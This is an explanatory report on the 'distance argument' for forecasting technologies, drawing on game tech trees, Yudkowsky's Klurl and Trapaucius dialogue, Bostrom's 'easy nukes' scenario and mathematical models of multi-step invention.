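# Judging how soon a technology will arrive from its distance to existing ones: the tech-tree distance argument

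## What the argument says and what it assumes

The tech-tree distance argument is a way of estimating when a technology will arrive by judging how much it needs beyond the tools, materials and knowledge that already exist. A tech tree, or technology tree, is a diagram in which arrows run from each technology to the ones it makes possible. People use the argument to conclude either that a technology is near or that it is far away.

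Two imaginary cases about nuclear weapons show the pattern. One analyst looks at a country with power reactors, trained physicists and its own uranium. She notes that it lacks only a plant for separating plutonium and a working bomb design, and she concludes that it could have a weapon within a few years. Another analyst looks at a people who hunt with bows and arrows. He notes that they have no metals, no engines, no chemistry and no written mathematics, and he concludes that they will not have a nuclear weapon for thousands of years. The two conclusions are opposite, but the reasoning has one form:

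1. The capability needs certain prerequisites, meaning tools, materials, skills or pieces of knowledge without which nobody can build it.
2. The actor (a country, a firm, a whole species) lacks only these ones.
3. Obtaining them takes about so long.
4. So the capability arrives about that long from now.

The analysts fill in lines 2 and 3 differently, and they also have to establish different things. An analyst who concludes "soon" needs a complete list of missing items, because a single overlooked one can take decades. The list can be incomplete if the conclusion is "not for ages", since further missing items would only lengthen the wait, but the analyst must then be sure that the listed items are necessary and that nobody can obtain them faster than expected.

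In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend identifying the assumptions behind forecasts about artificial intelligence in this way. They observe that experts with rival broad arguments tend to talk past each other, and the choice between them becomes a matter of taste. Stating the hidden assumptions can narrow the dispute to the one assumption on which people differ. In their classification of forecasting methods, the distance argument comes closest to a causal model, where the conclusion follows from facts about the situation and would change if those facts changed. Extending a trend, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, doesn't require an account of what leads to what.

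The step from line 3 to line 4 relies on the unstated assumptions that somebody will work on the missing items and that somebody will then put everything together. Armstrong and Sotala classify predictions of the form "if someone decides to do this, it will succeed" separately, as "plans". Predicting a date also requires claiming that someone will decide to do it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different lines:

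- Thought experiments probe whether an observer far more advanced than the builders can draw up the list and judge how long each item takes (lines 1 and 3). In one of them two fictional machine engineers, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue over whether a species with bows and arrows could soon have nuclear weapons.
- Mathematical models of processes with several stages test line 3, and in particular whether the number of missing steps tells anyone how long they will take.
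- The history of inventions tests the move from line 3 to line 4, because it shows how long people went without a device after they had everything they needed to make it.
- The history of nuclear weapons bears mostly on lines 1 and 2: what physicists before 1945 believed was missing, and what outsiders later believed other countries lacked.
- Psychological experiments on how well skilled people estimate the difficulties of beginners return to line 3, from the side of the person who already has the ability.
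- Forecasts that people published in advance test line 4 directly, date against date.

The argument has no settled name in the literature, so this report calls it the "distance argument". The nearest existing label, the "first-step fallacy", covers only one way of getting it wrong. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this term, coined by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, to criticise optimism about AI. He meant the belief that research moves along a continuum with AI at its end, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Climbing trees is not a prerequisite for a moon landing, so the date of a landing can't be estimated from how much closer to the moon the monkey got. The optimist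 Dreyfus had in mind measures progress without the list of prerequisites that line 1 requires. This objection removes the support for the optimist's date, but the date could still be right for other reasons.

### The technology tree

The diagram comes from games. Ghys's *Technology Trees*, a comparison of four historical strategy games, traces it to the 1980 board game Civilization and names Sid Meier as the first designer to build one into a video game, Sid Meier's Civilization of 1991. In the video game, a player leads a people from 4000 BCE to roughly the present and puts part of their work into researching one technology at a time. Each finished technology makes new buildings, military units and further technologies available. The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois says in Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* that Meier reportedly put the first tree together after only cursory research and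 meant to replace it with a "real" one later. Players liked the tree and it stayed, and the series went on to sell over 70 million copies.

The diagram is strictly a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, because a technology can have several parents, while a branch grows from only one larger branch. In Civilization IV, for example, the compass requires both iron working and sailing. A graph is a set of points with lines between them. "Directed" means that every line has an arrowhead, which here points from a prerequisite to what it makes possible. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so no technology is its own ancestor. Fortier-Dubois argues that real technologies have this structure too, since every invention descends from something earlier. But real tools improve each other in circles (good steel makes good machine tools, which help to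 make better steel), so the graph stays acyclic only if each improved version counts as a separate point.

Some games also offer more than one route to a technology. Ghys describes "or" links in Civilization IV, where either hunting or agriculture leads to animal husbandry, and either flight or artillery leads to rocketry. Alternative routes make distance harder to measure, because the number of missing steps depends on the route. An observer who knows only one route may also think a step is indispensable when the builders can do without it.

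Inside the game the distance argument is perfectly sound, because the designers wrote its premises into the rules. A player who still needs two technologies, at ten turns each, will have them in twenty turns. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of Civilization IV, defended this to Ghys as a requirement of good play: people who invest a known number of turns in gunpowder must be able to count on musketeers by a certain year, or they would be choosing at random. Slocombe, in *Playing Games with Technology*, sets out what such a design takes for granted:

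- Every technology has some use, and research never runs into a dead end.
- No technology exists outside the tree, and the tree itself never changes.
- A people never forgets what it has learned.
- The whole society works towards a single goal, and the player picks the result of the research before it begins.

None of this is guaranteed outside the game. A government or laboratory has no chart of future technologies to consult, and it may spend ten years on research that produces nothing useful.

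Historians and players have long complained that tech trees misrepresent the past. Fortier-Dubois, writing in Asterisk, summarizes their complaint as that the trees make progress look "linear, deterministic, and teleological", that is, like a single path with a fixed order and a destination known in advance. Ghys gives an example from Civilization IV, where mysticism leads to robotics through meditation, philosophy, nationalism, constitution, corporation, replaceable parts, industrialism and plastics. He asks whether there could really be no robotics without mysticism. Slocombe finds a similar oddity in Civilization V, where a people must understand refrigeration before penicillin, penicillin before ecology, and ecology before telecommunications. Meier himself has called the tree an optimistic, "progress-based view" of history.

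Fortier-Dubois accepts the complaint but thinks it applies mostly to choices that designers make to make a game playable. Some dependencies are plainly real, since nobody can blow glass without first being able to make it. For the distance argument, the useful part of the complaint about determinism is that an arrow may record only the order in which things happened once, in one part of the world, rather than a physical necessity. Anyone who counts such arrows as missing steps will overestimate the distance. Even an accurate tree describes only what already exists, and Fortier-Dubois denies that anyone can extrapolate from his own to the next big technology.

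The hourglass, for example, has arrows from three technologies: glassblowing, which supplies the bulbs; the water clock, which already measured time by flow through a hole; and the preparation of a dry filling that runs evenly. Glassblowing in turn has arrows from glassmaking and the blowpipe, and glassmaking has one from the furnace. A craftsman who knew both glassblowing and water clocks therefore lacked only the filling.

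Even a count this short depends on how finely the steps are divided. "Preparing a filling" could be one step or four: finding a material, grinding it, sieving it and drying it. Fortier-Dubois, who has compiled a database of historical inventions, faced the same choice, and his rule of thumb was that anything with its own Wikipedia page probably deserves its own point. A finer rule would increase the number of steps without moving the invention any further away.

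### Three meanings of "close"

People who call a technology close may mean that few steps (prerequisites) are missing, that little more effort (work, money and skill) is needed, or that it will exist within a few years. The argument moves from steps in line 2 to years in line 4, so it needs line 3 to link them.

A glassblower of the early Roman Empire was perhaps one step and a modest amount of work away from an hourglass, but the device took about thirteen more centuries to appear. Egypt had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and glassblowing began in the Middle East about 2,000 years ago. Glassblowing was therefore the gating prerequisite, the one that arrives last and so sets the earliest possible date. The earliest evidence of an hourglass that Fortier-Dubois reports in Asterisk is an Italian painting of 1338, and the engineer and historian Robert Balmer, cited in a University of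 Houston essay, likewise found no trace of one before the early 1300s. Although the hourglass is far simpler and cheaper than a mechanical clock or a water clock, the first mechanical clocks in Europe are slightly older.

That figure is uncertain, because evidence from antiquity is thin and earlier hourglasses may have vanished without a trace. The last step may also have been harder than it looks, since not every filling keeps good time. But even half that gap would be far too long for the remaining work to explain.

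Steps can also follow one another quickly. Fortier-Dubois recounts that inventors first demonstrated hot-air balloons near Paris in 1783, and within months aeronauts were filling balloons with lighter-than-air gases. This prompted Jean-Pierre Minckelers in Leuven to study flammable gases. He made gas from coal and built a prototype gas light in 1785. These steps took about two years, whereas a single step took more than a millennium in the case of the hourglass. Steps and effort describe how much work is needed once somebody starts. The number of years also depends on when somebody starts, and therefore on whether anyone has thought of the device, wants it and can pay for it.

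### The weak and the strong conclusion

Line 4 can be worded as a weak conclusion, that nobody can rule out early arrival, or as a strong one, that early arrival is likely. The weak conclusion requires only a single route that could be finished in the time available. The strong one requires estimates of the probability that the list of missing items is complete, that people will work on every item, and that all of them will be ready in time.

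A technology can be possible within a decade but unlikely to arrive by then, even if each missing item is likely to be ready. Suppose that five items are missing, that work on all five is under way, and that each has an 80 percent chance of being ready within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all five will be ready by then is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If everyone has overlooked a sixth item, with an independent 50 percent chance of being ready, the figure falls to about 16 percent.

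The same distinction applies to people who argue that a technology is far off. They can conclude that early arrival is unlikely from a long list of missing items with a rough estimate for each. To conclude that it is impossible, they need to show that at least one item is strictly necessary, has no substitute, and takes a minimum time that no amount of effort can shorten. The length of the list does not establish any of these conditions.

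Disputes about distance often go wrong because one side defends the weak conclusion while the other attacks the strong one. Which conclusion matters depends on what someone wants to use it for. A government deciding whether to guard against a rival's weapon may need only the weak conclusion if the weapon would be dangerous enough, but an investor who has to name the year a product will go on sale needs the strong one.

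## Thought experiments about distant observers and easy bombs

The case of the archers and the bomb comes from "On Fleshling Safety", an October 2025 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky asks readers to treat it as non-fiction in a fictional frame. Most of its 23,000 words are about whether creatures would obey the being who made them, and many readers read that part as an allegory about AI. The first debate is about distance and can be read without the rest.

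### The debate between Klurl and Trapaucius

Klurl and Trapaucius are engineers in a civilization of machines. Hundreds of millions of years ago, Trapaucius released a simple self-copying chemical on a planet. When he last stopped there, 20,000 years before the story opens, one species had begun to chip stones into handaxes and use them to make bows and arrows. He calls its members "fleshlings", and the species is recognizably human. Klurl is alarmed and wants to go there at once, with the ship's shields raised. Trapaucius thinks the shields would waste fuel, because only a nuclear explosion could harm the ship and he believes he can prove that the fleshlings don't have nuclear weapons yet.

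Trapaucius says he could assemble a nuclear device almost instantly if he started with purified uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion), the right tools and exact knowledge of the shape. The fleshlings on the planet have none of these, nor do they have centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the common form. Klurl answers that engineers always build centrifuges out of things that are not centrifuges. A missing tool is a reason to ask what is needed to make it, and then what is needed to make those things, until the answer is something the fleshlings already have.

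Trapaucius next argues from the fleshlings' bodies. Their hands would tear apart before they got a centrifuge up to speed, and their stomachs could not supply the energy to turn it. He presents this as a consequence of the conservation of energy. Klurl asks what Trapaucius would do in their place. An engineer with weak hands builds stronger ones, and an engineer without a reactor collects sunlight or burns fuel until he has refined enough uranium to run one. The energy calculation may well be correct, but it concerns muscle power, which a centrifuge does not require.

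Trapaucius then argues that fleshlings die too soon to learn how to build nuclear weapons. A machine child absorbs everything relevant within the first trillion tokens (small units of data) of its training, but a fleshling dies of old age after about a billion. Klurl points out that the two of them have often finished projects faster by working together. Trapaucius replies that each of them understands the whole project, whereas a thousand fleshlings who each knew a fragment would have nobody to divide up the work. Klurl suggests a network in which each worker understands only the neighbouring jobs, and markets in which demand coordinates people without a central plan. By Trapaucius's figures, roughly a thousand workers could learn the full trillion tokens in a lifetime if no two of them learned the same thing.

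Trapaucius objects that nobody has ever seen fleshlings do any of this. Klurl answers that machines exist, so somebody must have built the first ones. The only reasonable candidates are earlier creatures of flesh, who must have cooperated on projects that none of them could understand alone. Any proof that such creatures can't do this therefore contains a mistake. This is a good argument about what is possible eventually, but it doesn't show that 20,000 years would be enough. Trapaucius notices this and suggests that the ancient builders probably belonged to a later species that had evolved longer lives and direct transfer of skills.

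He also has experimental results showing that fleshlings could not learn to multiply 64-bit numbers (about twenty digits), even after a lifetime of examples and with strong incentives. Klurl says he knows of no step in making a nuclear weapon that requires such multiplication without external aids. Trapaucius finds it absurd that anyone could build a bomb without exact mental arithmetic. He counts this ability as a prerequisite because he has always had it, but a creature with paper or a calculating machine can do without it.

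The record of past progress is a different kind of evidence because it concerns time. Trapaucius had left recording devices on a nearby moon, and they showed that the fleshlings took about a million years to get from fire to bows and arrows. He wants to extrapolate from that pace. Klurl replies that this assumes the pace is constant. In roughly the last ten thousand years of the record, the fleshlings' clothing became more elaborate and ornaments appeared on their tools, which may mean they had crossed a threshold. Trapaucius answers that there is always some latest novelty, even when progress is slow and steady. He is right that an observer who treats every novelty as a threshold will find one in every period.

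Klurl then offers a precedent for sudden acceleration. Every machine child "ignites" in adolescence, when it gains access to its own circuits, redesigns them and begins to think far faster. Trapaucius says that fleshlings cannot see or alter their own brains. Klurl accepts this and concludes only that their ignition would be slower. They could still develop logic, mathematics and ways of testing ideas, and pass these on by example. Even a weak ignition might take them from bows through farming and metalworking to nuclear weapons in 20,000 years.

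Trapaucius's last argument is that fleshling brains run at one ten-millionth of machine speed. The dialogue equates their 20,000 years with about three months of machine thought, although dividing 20,000 years by ten million gives only about 18 hours. Klurl answers that the time still allows about 60 trillion sequential mental operations, which one of his subroutines has estimated is more than enough, in principle, to work out all the science behind nuclear weapons from scratch. Trapaucius says that it might be enough for an adult machine that used every operation well, but that fleshlings waste theirs. The debate ends without agreement, and when the ship arrives, the two engineers find present-day Earth.

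### What the two calculations leave out

Trapaucius extrapolates from the roughly 1,000,000 years the fleshlings took to get from fire to bows. At the same pace, they would cover 2 percent of that distance in another 20,000 years. If nuclear weapons are as far from bows as bows are from fire, 98 percent of the way would then remain.

The "if" is a large one, since inventions don't come in units that would allow anyone to compare the two distances. The calculation also depends heavily on the steady pace. Suppose that the distances are equal, and that the pace starts at its old average and then doubles every T years. After t years, the fleshlings will have made as much progress as they used to make in

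(T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1) years.

With a doubling time of 2,400 years, they would make about 1.1 million years' worth of progress in 20,000 years and have the bomb just in time for Klurl's visit. Halfway through the period they would have covered only about 6 percent of the distance, and an observer at that point might well agree with Trapaucius. With a doubling time of 24,000 years, they would cover less than 3 percent in the whole period. Nothing in the dialogue would let either engineer choose between these doubling times, and ornaments on tools are compatible with both.

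Klurl's calculation concerns thought. There are about 630 billion seconds in 20,000 years, so 60 trillion operations correspond to roughly 100 a second. That is the length of a single chain of thought, running day and night for the whole period. The figure takes no account of several things:

- People sleep and die, and each generation has to learn again what the last one knew. Klurl mentions these interruptions but doesn't subtract anything for them.
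- Much of the work isn't thinking. Somebody has to dig ore, build furnaces and wait for the results of experiments, and faster reasoning shortens only part of this.
- Many people think at the same time. This speeds up work on separate problems, but helps much less when each step needs the result of the one before.
- The number of operations that the science requires comes from Klurl's subroutine, and he doesn't explain how it got there.

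The total is also unreliable as a forecast. At 100 operations a second, the million years between fire and bows allowed about 3,000 trillion operations, fifty times Klurl's figure. If 60 trillion are enough to work out nuclear physics, the fleshlings had more than enough in that period, yet they only got as far as the bow. The number of operations available shows at most that slow thinking doesn't make the bomb impossible. Whether the fleshlings used the next 60 trillion any better depends on whether they had become better at thinking, which is part of the earlier disagreement about a threshold.

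The slowness of the brains should not affect the extrapolation, though it startles both engineers. Klurl partly recognizes this when he remarks that slow thinkers must also have needed less thought than he had assumed to get from fire to bows. Measured in thought, both periods shrink by the same factor of ten million, so the second is still 2 percent of the first.

### The view from far above

A reader who commented on the dialogue offers another explanation for Klurl's alarm. The reader suggests that a being with vastly more advanced technologies would see nuclear weapons as not much further along the tech tree than any primitive tool, even though the distance would seem enormous to the fleshlings.

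Suppose Klurl's civilization is on step 10,000 of a ladder of inventions, with the bow on step 10 and the bomb on step 200. The bow and the bomb are both in the lowest 2 percent of the ladder, but the fleshlings have climbed 10 steps in their whole history and have 190 to go before the bomb. The comparison with step 10,000 shows that much harder inventions exist, but it can't be used to estimate how long those 190 steps will take.

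Klurl never uses this argument, though he comes close when he says that an engineer like Trapaucius would hardly need 20,000 years to build a uranium refinery. His better arguments concern what a mind does when it meets an obstacle. Trapaucius has the same technology as Klurl, but to him the bomb looks impossibly far from the bow. Being far ahead can make the remaining steps look trivial, or it can make the judge's own methods look indispensable. A later section describes experiments that test how often each happens by having skilled people estimate the difficulties of beginners.

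### Objections to the dialogue

The most detailed criticism comes from a reader who signs as Veedrac and calls the dialogue a misuse of its form. Veedrac argues that Yudkowsky chose to have the engineers find Earth, so Klurl's guesses about farming, metals and markets come true even though nothing Klurl knew in the story pointed to them in particular. Readers know human history, so they supply the missing support without noticing.

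Veedrac uses a parody to argue that refuting bad reasons against a prediction does not supply good reasons for it. Two characters discuss the next number a random device will produce. One fears it will be 8,888,888,888, and the other gives increasingly foolish reasons why it won't be. The device then displays 8,888,888,888, and the first character claims to have won the argument.

Veedrac also objects that the method "disproves too much". An author can make any rule of thumb look wrong by having a foolish character apply it to a known exception and then revealing what happened. "Companies that have lost money for ten years don't become giants" and "a lump of metal can't destroy a city" would both fail this test, but the first could still be right nearly every time. The rule that hunters with bows don't have nuclear weapons 20,000 years later might be just as reliable.

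Another reader suggests that if somebody had seeded many Earths with the same primitive life, very few of them might have produced a technological civilization. This is a fair warning against generalizing from one planet, but Trapaucius had already seen hands, stone tools and bows, so the relevant question is how many planets that reach the bow go on to the bomb within 20,000 years. Veedrac mentions that other relatives of modern humans, such as *Homo floresiensis*, also made stone tools. That species left no civilization behind, so stone tools at least are a poor sign that one will follow. Nobody has a comparable sample for bows. The next section covers the mathematics of judging such odds from a single success.

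One of the dialogue's defenders replies that Klurl never predicts nuclear weapons. Klurl says only that Trapaucius can't rule them out, and he repeats when they reach the planet that this was his whole claim. On this reading, the coincidences don't weaken his argument, because his examples only have to be possible. An example from real history serves that purpose better than an invented one, because nobody can dispute that it could happen. The same defender says that a story in which a man prays and then wins the lottery is misleading, but one in which a man takes a woodworking class and then manages to build a table is not, because the second outcome is common in real life. Whether Yudkowsky's story is fair then depends on how often bows lead to bombs, which readers can't learn from the story itself.

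The defence works for the weak conclusion that early arrival can't be ruled out. Veedrac answers that Klurl also acts on his worry by insisting on leaving immediately and raising the shields. For that he needs more than a bare possibility. If losing the ship would be 10,000 times as bad as using up the fuel for the shields, raising them is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack that they would stop is above 1 in 10,000. Klurl's arguments make it plausible that the chance is that high, especially since Trapaucius has been experimenting on the fleshlings, but he doesn't estimate it. He says that calling the risk knowably small would claim too much knowledge, and the same is true of calling it knowably large enough to act on.

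### Easy nukes

Klurl knows all the relevant physics and is uncertain about the builders. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the opposite situation, in which the builders are ordinary humans and the uncertainty is about physics. He imagines an alternative history, which he calls "easy nukes", in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. In reality a bomb needs rare materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody could have known this before doing the physics.

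The scenario is part of a larger argument about dangerous inventions. Aeon's *none of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, which Bostrom co-wrote, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nuclear weapons were a grey ball. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilization almost certainly gets destroyed, unless it has extraordinarily strong policing or global government. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Bostrom's description of the aftermath of easy nukes, in which factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put together another bomb from stores or ruins. Like Klurl, Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

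Easy nukes is a case in which an analyst using the distance argument lists prerequisites that the builders don't need. An observer in 1930 might have reasoned that a city-destroying bomb would require an industrial effort, because every weapon of great power had required one. In Bostrom's imagined history, the observer would have been wrong by decades and billions of dollars, and studying the known technologies more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. The opposite forecast, that such a bomb was only a few steps away, would also have been unfounded, because a forecaster in 1930 could not have known that the bomb was possible at all.

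*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives figures that make the actual cost of nuclear weapons look less inevitable. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs perhaps 5 cents wholesale, so the same amount of energy costs about $50,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. A later American weapon, the B83, cost about $8,000 per kilotonne, including development. Energy therefore doesn't explain why the first bomb was so expensive. The comparison is rough, because the energy a bomb releases is not the energy its makers spend on separating materials. But it shows that an observer can infer little about the distance to a weapon from the size of its effect.

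Most of the difficulty in building a nuclear bomb lay in getting the material. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple for anyone who already had plutonium. No easy way of making plutonium is known. If Taylor was right, the real world and the world of easy nukes differ mainly in how hard the material is to get, and counting the steps to a bomb would hardly distinguish them.

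Nobody has stumbled on an easy way to make such a weapon, but Nielsen thinks this is weak evidence that none exists. Even billions of years of accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the subject can go straight to the promising ones. A long period without a discovery is therefore evidence mainly about undirected search, and much weaker evidence about what will happen once people know where to look. Trapaucius makes the same mistake when he uses a million years of slow progress to predict what creatures will do, though they may since have learned how to investigate things.

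The easy nukes scenario requires physics to be different from what people now believe, so a sceptic could dismiss it as a fantasy. Nielsen therefore builds a second case from ordinary chemistry. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and wide deserts of magnesium sand, each grain coated in a thin layer of inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But someone who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sand alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, so the fire would spread across the desert. The danger would look absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone could start the fire.

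The inhabitants are very close to catastrophe in both steps and effort, but it could be any number of years away, depending on when they learn the chemistry. An advanced observer who knew about magnesium could count the missing steps correctly and still be unable to say when it will happen.

### A map of dangerous technologies

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as a lottery and for asking mainly how to police its results. He proposes that researchers chart the real tech tree, including technologies that don't exist yet, and mark the dangerous ones, the black balls in Bostrom's urn, so that nobody builds them.

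Bostrom wrote that giving up dangerous lines of research looks unpromising as a general policy. Ćirković replies that repairing a car also looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars. A mechanic relies on a compact picture of which groups of parts do what and which of them tend to fail, rather than memorizing tens of thousands of parts. Ćirković argues that technology must always be mappable in a similar way, since engineers develop it through steps they can explain and justify, usually by reference to neighbouring technologies.

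He names exploratory engineering as a starting point: working out which techniques known physics allows and how people might plausibly reach them. He illustrates the finished product with Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005), in which communities choose a level of technology and a system of "tech locks" keeps them there. The locks rely on a complete database of human technologies. When the heroine pulls out one invention, every invention it requires comes with it.

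Existing methods are much more modest. Ćirković describes one family of them, fuzzy multi-attribute decision-making, which Heidary Dahooie and colleagues applied to the aerospace industry in 2021. Analysts use expert surveys, patent data or simulations to give a set of technologies imprecise ("fuzzy") scores on several criteria that may conflict. They then combine the scores into a ranking, in the simplest case by a weighted sum. This can help a company choose between technologies it has already listed, but it can't add one that nobody has thought of.

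Ćirković's proposal would need a good deal more than such rankings:

- entries for technologies that nobody has built, with all their prerequisites;
- every practicable route to each of them, since a single overlooked shortcut could make a distant danger a near one;
- facts about particular environments as well as laws of nature, because magnesium sand is dangerous on Nielsen's planet and hardly exists on Earth;
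- an assessment of the harm that each technology could do, alone or together with others.

To give warning times, the map would also need estimates of how long each step takes and who is likely to attempt it.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. The mechanic's picture works because somebody designed the car and knew all its parts, but the future tech tree has no designer. Exploratory engineering is also limited to known physics. A map made in 1930 could not have included the danger of easy nukes, because that danger came from physics that nobody yet knew.

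Ćirković anticipates the objection that the task is too complex. A critic might add that if nobody has predicted a technology, its links to present knowledge are probably faint. He answers with a list of failed claims of impossibility, including Auguste Comte's claim that people would never learn the chemical composition of distant stars and Orville Wright's that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. He concedes that this doesn't show that the map can be made, but he thinks it puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. The concession matters more than the list, because the list contains only pessimists who turned out to be wrong. A list of projects that really were too difficult would be at least as long.

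Publishing a good map might also be dangerous. Nielsen observes that with some weapons, knowing that a simple method exists, and roughly what it is, may be most of what a builder needs. The more precisely a map showed the short routes to a black ball, the more useful it would be to people who wanted to follow them. A partial map would still be useful, for instance to a government deciding which known materials to guard, but it would give no warning of routes its makers hadn't found.

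### What one counterexample can prove

One possible case in which an inference's premises are true and its conclusion is false is enough to show that the inference is invalid. Human history is such a case for Trapaucius's inference, "They have only bows, so they cannot have a bomb 20,000 years later". Humans once had only bows, no individual could learn all of nuclear engineering, and progress had been slow for a million years, but humans still built the bomb. Nielsen's planet is a counterexample to "nobody has ever seen such a thing, so it must be far away".

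Trapaucius could make the more careful claim that species with bows *rarely* have a bomb 20,000 years later. The dialogue doesn't test this claim, because Yudkowsky could have written the same story whether one such species in a thousand gets the bomb in that time or 999 do. To estimate the fraction, someone would have to follow many species or inventions, including the failures, and count how many succeeded in time.

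## What mathematical models say about steps and time

Forecasting from a list of missing steps also requires estimates of how long each step will take and which steps must wait for others. In the simplest model, the builders have the same chance of finishing a step in every year they work on it. If that chance is about one in ten, the step takes 10 years on average. Its duration is called exponential because the chance that the step is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/10). After five years of failure, the expected remaining time is still 10 years, so the model suits a search by trial and error better than the building of a dam.

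### Five missing steps

Suppose that five steps are missing and that each takes 10 years on average. If every step needs the result of the one before, the average total is 50 years. If five teams can work on all the steps at once, the capability arrives when the slowest team finishes, and the average is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 23 years.

With five teams, the first success comes after 2 years on average, a fifth of the time a single team would take. The next success, from one of the four remaining teams, takes another 2.5 years. The last three waits are 3.3, 5 and 10 years, so the wait for the final team makes up almost half of the total.

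Most real projects lie between these extremes. If two steps run in parallel, a third needs both, and the last two run in parallel after the third, the average total time is 15 + 10 + 15 = 40 years. Dependencies between steps affect the chance of early arrival even more than they affect the average. The chance of finishing all five steps within 10 years is about 10 percent if they run in parallel, but only 0.4 percent if they run in sequence.

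If one of the five steps instead averages 200 years, the total rises to 240 years in sequence and about 201 in parallel, even though the number of missing steps is still five. Whether the steps run in sequence or in parallel now hardly matters, and neither do the other four steps.

An analyst may also have overlooked a step. The table gives the average waits in years:

| What is missing | In sequence | In parallel |
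|---|---|---|
| Five steps averaging 10 years | 50 | 22.8 |
| Four steps averaging 10 years and one averaging 200 | 240 | 201.4 |
| Five steps averaging 10 years and an unlisted one averaging 10 | 60 | 24.5 |
| Five steps averaging 10 years and an unlisted one averaging 200 | 250 | 201.6 |

The parallel figures in the last two rows are too low for most real cases, because people can't start work on a step they haven't identified. If the builders discover the sixth step only when they try to combine the other five, its full duration is added to the time already spent, and the averages rise to 33 and 223 years.

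The same count of five is therefore compatible with 23 years and with 240, and other durations would widen the range without limit. A count is more useful for estimating time when the steps are numerous, similar and in sequence. A hundred steps that average 10 years each take 1,000 years on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 100 years, because slow and fast steps largely cancel out. Five such steps take 50 years on average, with a standard deviation of 22 years. But an analyst who knows that the steps are similar already knows roughly how long they take, and the estimate depends mostly on that knowledge.

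### Inventions made from earlier inventions

These sums treat the duration of each step as fixed, but finishing one step often makes others easier, because the result is a new part to build with. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Each time somebody makes one of these things, new ones come within reach. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190, so the possibilities grow faster than the parts. This growth doesn't determine how fast anyone will realize the possibilities, since most pairs are useless and somebody has to find the good ones.

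In the economic model of *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station develops better plants by crossing existing varieties. Knowledge can therefore build on itself. But the station also has to grow each cross to see whether it is any good. The paper's main theme is that growth is ultimately limited more by the work of turning potential ideas into usable ones than by a shortage of ideas. A station with 100 varieties has 4,950 possible crosses, and at 50 trials a year it needs 99 years to test them all. With 1,000 varieties, it has almost 500,000 possible crosses but can still run only 50 trials a year, so progress speeds up only if the capacity for trials grows as well.

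Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, simulated how new technologies are built by combining existing ones. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. The program started with one primitive circuit, the NAND gate, and a list of useful functions such as comparing or adding numbers. At each step it wired between 2 and 12 existing circuits together at random. If the result came closer to a listed function than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a single component for later combinations.

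Within 250,000 steps, runs of the basic experiment produced circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder, which adds two numbers of four binary digits each. A version with a short list of goals, chosen because they help with addition, produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Blind search would have had no real chance of finding an 8-bit adder, because more than 10^177,554 possible functions have the same numbers of inputs and outputs. The program found it by building on simpler circuits that were useful in themselves.

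Arthur and Polak then removed one goal from the short list, the full adder, which adds two digits and a carried one. Without it, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. When the full adder was on the list, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first, because partial solutions to one problem also helped with the other. With that goal removed, nothing caused the program to keep those partial solutions. Arthur suggests in *An Experiment in Evolution* that, similarly, radar might not have developed without a need for radio communication. A device can remain a few steps away because nobody has a use for the things in between, and an analyst who lists only tools and knowledge would miss this kind of obstacle.

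Arthur describes long gaps in these experiments in which little happened, followed by bursts after a key circuit appeared. A full adder might arrive after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders fairly soon afterwards. An observer at step 31,000 would have had no sign that these adders were close. Some complicated functions never arrived, and these differed from run to run. With the broad list of goals, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps for a 4-bit adder, ten times as many as the focused version needed for the harder 8-bit adder.

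Engineers rarely wire things together at random, as Arthur and Polak acknowledge, so the number of steps can't be converted into years. The method also depended on orderly problems, in which solving the intermediate goals helps with the final one. A large adder, for example, repeats the pattern of a small one. The program did worse when Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate goals with arbitrary functions of the same size.

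Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, examine when it is useful to turn a combination of components into a single component, which they call "technological recursion". Their example is GPS, which has three components (atomic clocks, satellites and receivers) for someone who can get those ready-made, and at least 13 for someone who can't. The number of missing parts therefore depends on which combinations other people have already turned into finished units.

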